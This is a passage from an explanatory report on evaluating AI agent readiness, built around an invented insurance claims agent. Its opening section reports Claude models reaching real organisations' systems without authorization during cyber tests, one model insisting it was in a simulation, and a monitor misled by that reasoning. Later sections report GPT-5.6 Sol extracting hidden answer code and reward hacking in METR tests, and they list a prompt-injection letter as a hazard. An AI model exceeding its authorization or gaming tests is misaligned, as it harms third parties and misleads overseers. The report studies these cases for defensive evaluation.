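A written operating condition may be false. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and the task of retrieving hidden information from a target computer. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

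Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner whose test environment it used. Neither company knew about the connection until July, when Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs. That review missed the earliest incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Checking the connection before each test would have been far less work than these reviews.

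The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to target. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that one target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. In effect, the model treated anything not forbidden as allowed. When researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

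Clearer conditions might not have been enough for every model. Anthropic at first saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly maintained that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In reruns, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

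The Mythos 5 incident is also a reason not to rely on a model to report that it has left its domain. When Anthropic tried new monitoring software on the record of the incident, the software missed the problem because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. A check of network traffic wouldn't have depended on the model's account. The exit signals in the claims agent's ODD therefore come from software separate from the agent, such as the payment program and the access log.

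Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every cybersecurity evaluation and to monitor each run as it happens. Every prompt should specify what is in and out of scope. It should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the description turns out to be wrong.

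The insurer can check its invented ODD in the same way before each round of tests and after each change to the product. It could request a payment of $2,001 to see whether the payment software refuses it, try to open a website from the agent's machine, and submit a receipt in French. It should also confirm that each rejected case reaches a member of staff, because an exit signal only helps if someone receives the case.

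## Separating the contributions of people, scaffold and model

A demonstration produces one score for the model and all its support together. To estimate how well the system will score once deployed, an evaluator can list the support and rerun the system without the items the product will lack. Measuring each item's contribution takes more runs, and the contributions often don't add up to the total effect.

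### An inventory of support

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines a harness as the part of the system that, at each step of a run, builds the model's context, carries out the model's action, and decides whether to stop. Following a run in this order is a good way to find the support in a scaffold. Prompts and memory shape the context. Tools, permissions, retries and checkers affect what happens to the model's actions, and the budget limits how long the run can continue. Task selection and human help are outside this loop, so they are easier to overlook.

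In the invented example, the insurer draws up this inventory:

| Support | In the invented demonstration | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Vendor's instructions, unchanged during the test | Shipped |
| Tools | Document reader, policy lookup, payment software | Shipped |
| Memory | Notes on the current case | Shipped |
| Retries | Up to three attempts per decision | Shipped |
| Checker | Automatic review before a case closes | Shipped |
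| Budget | Same spending and time limits as the product | Shipped |
| Task selection | 200 past cases, with documents prepared by hand | Test-only |
| Permissions | Reading the case and policy, paying the account on file | Shipped |
| People | Operator who steps in | Test-only |

An item counts as shipped only if the product will have it at the same setting. For budgets, OpenAI lists turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost. Each needs checking, because a product could match the demonstration on cost while giving the agent much less time. All 200 cases are inside the agreed ODD, so the staff who handle cases outside it do not affect the figures below.

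The inventory should also record who makes the important decisions, because the scaffold can account for most of a system's performance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable source, removes duplicates and submits the result. The standard scaffold handled retries, duplicates and submission in fixed code. The language models Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

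Zhang and colleagues then left these decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones, which the original scoring had not done. On a task with duplicate records, all seven models had submitted identical data under the standard scaffold. This time, four scored 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and the other two scored 0.

An evaluator can run a similar check by replacing the model in the scaffold with a simple script or a much weaker model. If the score hardly changes, the scaffold or the scoring method is producing it. This may not matter to a customer if the scaffold ships with the product, but fixed code handles only the problems its programmers foresaw.

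Removing too much support can test the model on work it would not do in the product. In the trade benchmark, Llama 3.3 collected about 83% of the records when the scaffold wrote the final file, but it submitted nothing when it had to write out the records itself. If a product's scaffold writes the file, the model would never have to do this, so the lower score would be weak evidence of how well the product works.

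Scaffolds also differ in how tightly they direct an agent. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, tested scaffolds of increasing strength on a research task. The agent had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000, with ten rounds to improve its choice. After each round, a fixed program trained an image-reading model on the chosen examples and reported its average score on eight benchmarks. When the examples were chosen at random, the model's average score was 31.9.

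| Scaffold | What it adds | Mean score | Range across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | Nothing beyond the task, tools and rules | 33.7 | 32.5–34.0 |
| Light I | Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 33.7–34.0 |
| Light II | Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.4–33.7 |
| Heavy I | Agent must cite evidence and state a hypothesis before each change | 32.9 | 32.5–33.3 |
| Heavy II | Agent must adapt a published method in each round | 34.0 | 32.6–34.9 |

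The stronger scaffolds weren't always better. Under Heavy I, the agent based 91% of its rounds on concrete evidence, up from 57% with the open prompt, but its scores fell. Heavy II produced the best result, 34.9, which beat published methods that used ten times as many examples, but another Heavy II session scored only 32.6. The ladder shows how much a scaffold requires of the agent, so how much it helps has to be tested. Kang and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scaffold strength alongside final scores.

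### Bounds on what the operator contributed

The earlier range for the claims agent working alone, 74% to 94%, came from two totals and the assumption that the operator never made a case worse. A log of each case's outcome gives better bounds. In the invented demonstration, the agent correctly closed 152 of the 160 cases it handled alone, and 36 of the 40 cases where the operator helped also ended correctly.

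Nobody knows how the 40 helped cases would have ended without the operator. If the agent had failed them all, it would have closed 152 of 200 cases correctly, or 76%. If it had succeeded in them all, it would have closed 192, or 96%. In general, if *u* unaided cases succeed and *h* of *n* cases receive help, the success rate without help for those cases is between

*u*/*n* and (*u* + *h*)/*n*

The upper bound is higher than the demonstrated 94% because the operator may have caused the four failures among the helped cases. The width of the range is the share of cases that received help, *h*/*n*, which here is 20 points, too wide to be of much use to the insurer. These bounds assume that the operator's presence didn't affect the other 160 cases. An operator who tidied the agent's notes between cases, for example, would have helped with later ones too.

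### Classifying interventions

The details of each intervention can help narrow the range. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classifies human help in a study of computational reproducibility, which means rerunning a scientific paper's code to see whether it gives the published result. Five people worked on 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with an agent. In 19 of the 25 runs with an agent, the agent did all the work. Help in the other six ranged from minor suggestions to redirecting the agent after a major error, and in one run the person had to clarify the task's scope at length before the agent could begin.

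In the 19 runs, people still started the computing environment and launched the agent. The study also included people working without an agent, who took 2.11 times as long as people with one. The researchers needed that comparison to estimate how much the agent helped.

Classifying interventions by cause, such as an agent's mistake or a software crash, helps a developer decide what to fix. To judge readiness, the evaluator needs to know what would have happened to the task if nobody had been there. The operator should therefore record each intervention as it happens, including who started it and what the agent was about to do. Clicking "continue" counts as an intervention if the run would otherwise have stopped. Someone who doesn't know how the case ended should then classify the interventions, because a good outcome can make a crucial correction look minor.

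### Replaying the cases without help

The insurer can also let the agent finish the helped cases alone. In the invented example, the vendor saved the state of each case just before the operator acted. The insurer restores these 40 states and lets the agent continue without help:

| What the operator did | Cases | Correct in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a misread document or a wrong decision | 14 | 1 |
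| Answered a question from the agent | 9 | 2 |
| Restarted software after a crash | 6 | 1 |
| Stepped in as a precaution | 6 | 6 |
| Stopped a wrong payment | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 10 |

The agent succeeds in 10 of the 40 cases. Adding the 152 unaided successes gives 162 of 200, or 81%, so the operator appears to have contributed 13 points to the 94%. The operator's interventions in the six precautionary cases were unnecessary.

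Replaying only the runs in which the operator intervened can overestimate the agent's success rate if the replays start from the beginning. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every case, and the operator steps in on the 40 of 200 runs that go wrong. If the evaluator restarts those 40 cases from the beginning, the agent will succeed in about 32 of them, and the combined success rate will appear to be 96%. This estimate is too high because the agent gets a second attempt only at the cases that went wrong. Replaying from the moment before the intervention avoids most of this bias because the agent's earlier mistakes remain. Rerunning all 200 cases from the beginning also avoids it, but requires 200 runs instead of 40.

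Chance also affects a replay, since an agent may act differently each time. A second replay of the 40 cases might produce 7 or 13 successes, which would put the overall rate at 79.5% or 82.5%. Repeating each case several times would reduce this uncertainty.

A saved state may also be incomplete. If the operator phoned a customer for a missing receipt, the customer may have sent it by the time of the replay, and the agent will then find a document it wouldn't have had without the call. Actions outside the test system, such as a real payment, can't be undone, so the evaluator has to simulate them.

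The scoring program can also read the wrong state. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found this error in results from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The benchmark's scoring function resets a database to work out the correct final state, then leaves it in that state. This causes no error in the benchmark's own program, but Chen's harness scored each run again afterward and so compared the correct state with itself, giving an apparent success rate of 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first.

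Chen's replay repeated recorded actions without running the agents again, so it corrected the scores but couldn't show what an agent would do without help. Chen also recommends testing a scorer on runs with known answers. The insurer could submit one replay in which the agent does nothing, which should fail, and another that follows the correct decision exactly, which should pass.

### Harm that the operator prevented

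When an operator prevents a harmful act, that act does not appear in the results. In the invented demonstration, none of the 200 closed cases involved an overpayment of more than $500. If the true rate of such overpayments were *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence (the *rule of three*), or 1.5% for 200 cases.

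This bound is correct for the agent with the operator watching. But the operator's log shows that the agent tried to make five overpayments of this size, and that the automatic checker approved all five. Without the operator, the observed rate would have been 5 in 200, or 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 5.7%. The insurer's limit is one case in 1,000, so even the lower end of the interval is eight times the limit. At 400 cases a day, a rate of 2.5% would mean ten serious overpayments a day.

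Five is also a minimum. In some cases, the operator corrected a misread receipt early, so the agent never got as far as requesting a payment. Some of those cases would probably have ended in an overpayment too, and the insurer can look for them in the replays. To support a limit of one in 1,000 with no observed failures, the insurer would then need about 3,000 cases (3 ÷ 0.001) without the operator.

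### Removing the checker and the prepared documents

The 81% figure still depends on hand-prepared documents. To separate their effect from the checker's, the insurer runs a *factorial comparison*, which tests every combination of the items in question. It runs the same 200 cases in each of four configurations, all without the operator:

| Invented results without the operator | Original documents | Prepared documents |
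|---|---|---|
| No checker | 50% | 70% |
| Checker | 72% | 81% |

The product will have the checker and the customers' original documents, so its figure is 72%. With 200 cases, the margin of error is about six points either way, which still leaves the product far below the insurer's target of 95%.

A common shortcut is to remove one item at a time from the full setup. Removing only the checker reduces success from 81% to 70%, and removing only the prepared documents reduces it to 72%. The two losses add up to 20 points, but removing both items lowers success by 31. Each separate loss is small because the remaining item prevents many of the same errors. For example, if the agent misreads a blurred amount, the checker may catch the mistake, and a clean copy would have prevented it.

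Starting with neither item and adding one at a time gives the opposite impression. The checker alone adds 22 points and the documents alone add 20, which suggests a combined effect of 42. A fairer way to divide the 31 points is to average each item's effect over both orders:

Checker: ½ · [(72 − 50) + (81 − 70)] = 16.5 points

Documents: ½ · [(70 − 50) + (81 − 72)] = 14.5 points

Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*. The components' shares always add up to the whole effect, and they can help a developer decide what to improve, but they don't predict how the product will perform. Subtracting the documents' share from 81% gives 66.5%, which doesn't match the result of any configuration.

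Two items may also depend on each other. Suppose a new tool helps only if the prompt explains it, so that success is 50% with neither the tool nor the explanation, 50% with either one alone, and 81% with both. Removing either item would then lower success by 31 points, and adding the two drops would give 62 points, twice the actual combined effect.

The overlap between the checker and the documents is harder to measure than the product's success rate. It is 11 points here (70 + 72 − 50 − 81), but its margin of error would be about 12.5 points if the insurer had used a different sample of 200 cases for each configuration. Using the same cases throughout usually reduces this margin.

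The evaluator also has to keep other conditions the same. When *MedicalHarness* compares harnesses, it fixes the tasks, model version, model servers, context length, deadline and random seeds. Each harness keeps its own prompts, tool formats and retry rules, since these are part of what the study compares.

A full factorial comparison soon becomes impractical, since nine items, each present or absent, would require 512 configurations. The insurer can judge readiness from one run of the product's own configuration. To learn more about particular items, it should withdraw the human help first. An operator who is still present will make up for anything else the evaluator removes, so the checker, for example, might appear to contribute nothing.

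### How much scaffolds have changed scores

Published comparisons confirm that a scaffold can have a large effect, but its size depends on the model and the task. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve web research and reading files. The baseline was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. A second scaffold divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and a third made the model write a complete plan before using any tools.

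On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% of the questions right with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. But ReAct also had different tools (a web browser instead of web search, and no text editor), so the gap combines the effects of the tools and the loop. The 28-point gap also excludes runs that hit a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, which mostly affected the other two scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

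The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of how each organizes the work. On the harder level, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% with the plan written in advance and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater. The difference is about 11 points, but the confidence intervals overlap because there were only 86 questions. On the easier level, GPT-5.5's scores with the two scaffolds differed by less than a point (84.9% and 84.3%).

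Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this was true on the easier level, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3 points for Opus 4.7. On the harder level, the gap was 26 points for Haiku and 28 for Opus. A company therefore can't assume that a better model will make up for a poor scaffold on difficult work.

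A scaffold that suits one model may be wrong for another. Nadgir and colleagues tested agents on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, which has 39 tasks in computational reproducibility. GPT-5.4 completed 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex CLI but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, where it completed all the tasks, than in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it completed 92.3%. The Claude runs used different reasoning settings, so the scaffold may not explain all of Claude's difference.

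GPT-5.4 may have done so badly in CORE-Agent because it often read answers off images of charts. According to the logs, it did this in 56% of its runs there, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Across all the agents, reading a chart worked 93% of the time after the original code had run without errors, but only about half the time as a fallback when the code had failed. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold can't be cleanly separated, because the scaffold limits which approaches are available and the model determines how well they work.

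A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds while failing different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 82.1% of the 39 tasks with both CORE-Agent and another harness, OpenCode, but the outcome differed on 12 tasks. If a vendor changes its scaffold and the overall score stays the same, the customer should still check which cases now fail.

Other studies have found that changing the harness can change which of two models scores higher. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude scored higher than GPT on hard command-line tasks in the OpenHands harness but lower in three other harnesses, by as much as 30 points. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview did better than MiniMax on software repairs in Codex CLI but worse in OpenCode.

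Small tests can exaggerate such reversals. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, using 15 tasks for each combination. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold but came last in another. However, none of the differences was statistically significant, and chance alone could produce variation of about 0.267.

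### When the scaffold made little difference

METR (2026) tested whether its time-horizon estimates were too low because it used simple general-purpose scaffolds instead of commercial ones. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, METR's own scaffold, for GPT-5. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples of the results, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

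Claude Code and Codex may have shown no advantage partly because people usually check in on them during use, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. A scaffold built for use with people may lose some of its value without them, which is another case of two kinds of support depending on each other.

Some effects of a harness are visible only in certain measures. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research tasks. The three models ranked in the same order in every harness setting, and the best score from three attempts changed by at most 0.035. The average score changed more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi, because some harnesses gave more consistent results. A demonstration showing only the best attempt would have hidden most of that improvement.

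*Harness-Bench* (2026) found a similar contrast with ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks. The average score of one model, listed as GPT Sol, varied little between harnesses, with a standard deviation of 1.93 points. But the share of tasks on which it earned full credit differed by 9.12 points between the best and worst harness. The full-credit rate matters more to a company that needs a case to be entirely right.

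Scaffolds may also matter less in some safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared calling a model directly with using three scaffolds. According to Starace's summary, it covered six models and 62,808 results, and the scaffolds had small effects once the question format was the same. But three of its four main benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and its ReAct agent had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt, so the results don't show how a scaffold affects the safety of an agent that can send money.

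The studies suggest that switching between well-made general-purpose harnesses often changes performance little, while a poor match between model and harness can lower it a lot. None of them gives a correction that an insurer could apply to a vendor's score, so the insurer would have to test its own configuration.

### Why more tasks can't replace more scaffolds

A model's first place on a large benchmark may still be due to its scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* by applying *generalizability theory* to 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. This method, which comes from educational testing, divides the variation in scores into its sources.

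For a benchmark on which every model attempts *n* tasks in each of *k* scaffolds, their formula for the reliability of the model ranking is, in simplified notation,

*M* ÷ (*M* + *T*/*n* + *S*/*k* + *E*/(*n* · *k*))

*M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *T* is the variance from some models suiting particular tasks, *S* is the variance from some models suiting particular scaffolds, and *E* is the remaining variance. A reliability near 1 means the ranking would probably hold with other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind, and one near 0 means the ranking mostly reflects the conditions of the test.

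Adding tasks reduces *T*/*n* and *E*/(*n* · *k*), but it leaves *S*/*k* unchanged. Even with infinitely many tasks, reliability can't exceed

*M* ÷ (*M* + *S*/*k*)

For example, suppose *M* = 1, *S* = 1, *T* = 2 and *E* = 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.64. Using 500 tasks raises it only to 0.66, close to the limit of 0.67, because adding tasks doesn't reduce the error from testing only two scaffolds. Using six scaffolds with 50 tasks raises it to 0.82, with less than a third as many runs as the 500-task design.

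A scaffold that improved every model equally wouldn't affect this formula, because the ranking would stay the same. The problem comes from scaffolds that help some models more than others, as CORE-Agent did with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that, on the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, rankings of whole systems have a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the models inside those systems have a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. The system figures are higher partly because differences between scaffolds count as real differences between systems. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks.

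These estimates are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the models. For Online-Mind2Web the estimate is 0.15, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability of ranking models across many kinds of work from 0.44 to 0.75.

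*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examined 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. When the scaffold changed, a small subset of tasks could still predict how agents ranked but became much worse at predicting their scores. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

This is a problem because readiness depends on reaching a target. A leaderboard may help the insurer choose which claims agents to test, but the top-ranked agent could still fall short of 95%.

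### Successes that the test made possible

A test can also help an agent by accident, if a task contains a shortcut that makes reward hacking possible. Such a shortcut is test-only support, and it can affect an estimate more than the choice of scaffold does. For example, excluding successes that came from reward hacking roughly halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4.

METR had more difficulty with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

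| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

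METR usually counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for judging readiness, since a customer needs the actual work and the shortcut probably won't exist in deployment. But it may underestimate what the model could have done without the shortcut, so fixing the task and rerunning it gives better evidence. METR also suspects that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats.

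Finding runs that exploit a shortcut takes human work. METR runs each task six times, flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then has several people review the flagged runs. An evaluator who reads only the failed runs would miss the ones that exploit a shortcut, because they look like successes.

The insurer's invented test could have such a shortcut, because its 200 cases are past cases and some files may still contain the letter that told the customer how much the company would pay. An agent that copied the amount from the letter would appear to have judged the claim correctly in all four configurations. The insurer should remove these letters, search the logs for runs in which the agent opened one, and run those cases again.

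## Finding the conditions under which a working system causes harm

Running a system without its test-only support shows how often it fails. To prevent the harmful failures, a developer also needs to know which circumstances cause them. These failures often happen without any malfunction in the system. In the invented claims example, the document reader might return its best guess at a blurred amount, as the vendor designed it to, and lead the agent to pay a customer $600 too much. Carmakers use ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), to look for such circumstances.

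### Why carmakers needed a second standard

The older automotive standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming error. It is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe, so danger arises only when something departs from the design. ISO wrote ISO 21448 for systems where this assumption fails because they must interpret their surroundings with complex sensors and software. For example, a car may mistakenly brake for a road sign even though none of its parts is broken.

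ISO calls the underlying weakness a *functional insufficiency*. It can be a gap in the specification, for example if designers never considered an uncommon road sign, or a limit on performance, such as a camera's limited range. The weakness does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. Machine learning makes such weaknesses harder to list in advance. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, note that a learned system may react unpredictably to new events or treat similar inputs inconsistently.

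A component can matter a lot under one safety standard and very little under another. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a perception module that engineers rate as non-critical under ISO 26262 but that creates a hazard by failing to identify objects in certain conditions.

### Known and unknown, hazardous and harmless

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For the invented claims agent, they might look like this before the analysis begins:

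| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clear receipt in dollars | A blurred digit that the agent misreads |
| Unknown | An unfamiliar layout that the agent reads correctly | A receipt in pesos that the agent pays in dollars |

ISO (2019), the first version of the standard, set goals for three of these areas but none for unknown harmless scenarios. The goals were to maintain or enlarge the known harmless area, to shrink the known hazardous area by improving the function or restricting its use, and to shrink the unknown hazardous area by searching it. Each hazard found in the search moves into the known hazardous area, so a longer list of known problems can be a sign of progress.

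### From the specification to the hazards

The process begins with a specification of what the system should do, how its parts work, what their limits are, and which people and other systems it depends on. The claims agent's operational design domain (ODD) and its inventory of support cover much of this. The insurer also has to write down assumptions that seem too obvious to mention, for example, that every amount on a receipt is in US dollars.

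Engineers then identify hazards by their consequences and leave the causes for later. The claims agent could pay too much, pay too little, or keep a customer waiting. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), engineers may exclude a behavior from the analysis only if each hazard it creates is harmless or generally controllable by people. They could exclude a one-cent rounding error but not underpayments, because some customers wouldn't notice them.

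This analysis also has to cover conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD). The insurer's legibility check misses some illegible documents, so the insurer needs to know what the agent does when it receives one.

For each remaining hazard, the developer sets an *acceptance criterion*, which defines how much risk is tolerable. The insurer's existing criterion for serious overpayments is that no more than one case in 1,000 may be overpaid by more than $500.

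### Looking for triggering conditions

The next step is to find weaknesses and the conditions that activate them. The insurer's first list might include these:

| Triggering condition | Weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A blurred scan in which $180 looks like $780 | The document reader returns a plausible amount without a warning | The agent overpays by $600 |
| A letter telling the agent to approve the claim in full | The agent can't reliably separate evidence from instructions | The agent pays for an excluded loss |
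| A Mexican receipt for "$1,800", meaning pesos | The specification doesn't mention currency | The agent pays $1,800 for an item worth roughly $100 |

All three cases can be inside the ODD. The ODD includes Spanish documents and letters that try to instruct the agent, and a blurred 1 may look like a legible 7. An obviously wrong amount, such as $78,000, would be less dangerous because the payment software would reject it.

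Tools that each work correctly can also cause harm in combination, even when nobody attacks the agent. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a hypothetical calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues.

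To anticipate such cases, Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in the interactions between parts. They list the people the agent affects, what each person values, and how each could lose it, then work back to the behavior that would cause the loss. The user in this example values privacy, so the analyst asks which of the agent's actions could disclose private information.

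### Each item of support is a place to look

Analysts can also use STPA to examine support. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the action is missing, is taken when it shouldn't be, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies these questions to an engineer's command to shut down a model. For an inventory of support, it is often enough to ask what happens when each item is absent, late or wrong.

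| Support in the invented product | Absent | Late | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | The agent relies on the claim form alone | The agent decides before the last page arrives | $180 becomes $780 |
| Policy lookup | The agent guesses what the policy covers | The agent uses terms from before a renewal | The agent gets another customer's policy |
| Retries | A brief outage ends the case | A second attempt begins before the first payment registers, and the customer gets paid twice | The agent changes its reasoning until the checker accepts it |
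| Automatic checker | Mistakes go straight through | The payment leaves before the check finishes | The checker approves $780 because it uses the same misread text |

The answers for the checker are especially important because it can't catch a misread amount if its only evidence is the document reader's output. A separate reading of the original image would be better evidence, if the two readers don't make the same mistakes.

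Support that exists only in testing also belongs in this exercise, and its "absent" column describes the deployed product. Without hand-prepared documents, the agent will receive blurred scans, and without the operator, nobody will stop the resulting payment. The "wrong" column also applies to human support. For example, a remote operator's mistaken answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus that was loading. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard.

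*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to the support inside an AI tool for safety analysis, including its validators, voting harness and on-call engineer. The hazards it found included a report being emailed with validation errors unresolved and governing principles changing between runs. Evaluating only the quality of the model's answers could easily have missed both.

### Foreseeable misuse

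ISO 21448 requires engineers to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, in which people use a system in ways its maker didn't intend. *Direct misuse* can trigger the harmful behavior, as when a driver turns on a driving system designed for highways in a city and the car doesn't react to a stop sign. *Indirect misuse* makes the behavior harder to control or its consequences worse. For example, a driver who has fallen asleep can't correct a steering error, even though falling asleep didn't cause it.

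In the claims example, an employee might misuse the agent directly by sending it business claims to clear a backlog, when it was designed for households. Indirect misuse could come from a reviewer who approves payments by habit. Suppose the insurer responds to the first round of analysis by requiring an employee to approve every payment above $500. Most of the agent's requests will be correct, so the reviewer may gradually stop opening the documents. Doshi and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation lead to this kind of habit.

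At the rate seen in the demonstration, the agent would attempt at least ten serious overpayments a day. The insurer's limit allows 0.4 a day, so the reviewer would have to catch at least 96% of them. The insurer could test this by mixing wrong payments into the reviewer's ordinary work, so that they don't stand out, and blocking any that the reviewer approves. If the reviewer caught all of about 75 planted errors, the insurer could be 95% confident that the detection rate is at least 96% (0.96⁷⁵ ≈ 0.05).

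### Changing the function or restricting its use

Under ISO 21448, engineers can reduce a risk that is too high by modifying the system, restricting the function, handing control to a person, or making misuse less likely. The insurer could add a second document reader, send foreign receipts to staff, or keep the reviewer. Each remedy has drawbacks and may create new hazards. Sending more cases to staff could fill a queue that is already close to its limit, and a second reader will sometimes disagree with a correct first reading. Engineers therefore update the specification and repeat the analysis after each change.

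Doshi and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important restrictions in software outside the agent. Their design blocks some actions, requires others, lets safe ones proceed, and needs a person's confirmation only for ambiguous or high-stakes cases. For example, the claims payment software could block payment for any category of loss the policy excludes, no matter what a letter has led the agent to write. Asking for confirmation only in difficult cases also gives the reviewer fewer routine requests to approve without scrutiny.

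### Testing the known hazards

Once the remaining risk looks acceptable on paper, the developer plans how to test it. For a known hazard, engineers can create the triggering condition deliberately instead of waiting for it to occur. ISO 21448 includes a way to break down the rate of hazardous behavior, which Betschinske and colleagues write as

*E*[hazardous behavior] = *P*(hazardous behavior | trigger) · *E*[trigger]

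The rate of harmful behavior is how often the trigger occurs multiplied by the chance that the system fails when it does. Suppose 2% of claims contain a blurred amount, and the agent turns 5% of those into serious overpayments. Blurred amounts alone would cause one serious overpayment per 1,000 claims, which is the most the insurer allows.

Testing the trigger separately requires far fewer cases. Suppose 2% of cases have blurred amounts, and the insurer wants these to cause no more than one serious overpayment in 5,000 cases overall. The agent may then fail on at most 1% of the blurred cases. Testing about 300 blurred cases without a failure would support this with 95% confidence, whereas a random sample would need about 15,000 cases to include as many blurred ones. The 2% is also an estimate. If the insurer establishes both percentages with 95% confidence, it can have at least 90% confidence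 in the overall rate it gets by multiplying them. The test scans must also resemble real ones, since artificial blur may be easier or harder to read than the blur in customers' photographs.

### Searching for hazards nobody has listed

Testers can't write a targeted test for a condition they haven't thought of, so carmakers look for unknown hazards through long road tests, simulation and random variation of scenarios. A demonstration with prepared inputs adds almost nothing to this search, because the preparation removes the conditions that testers are trying to find.

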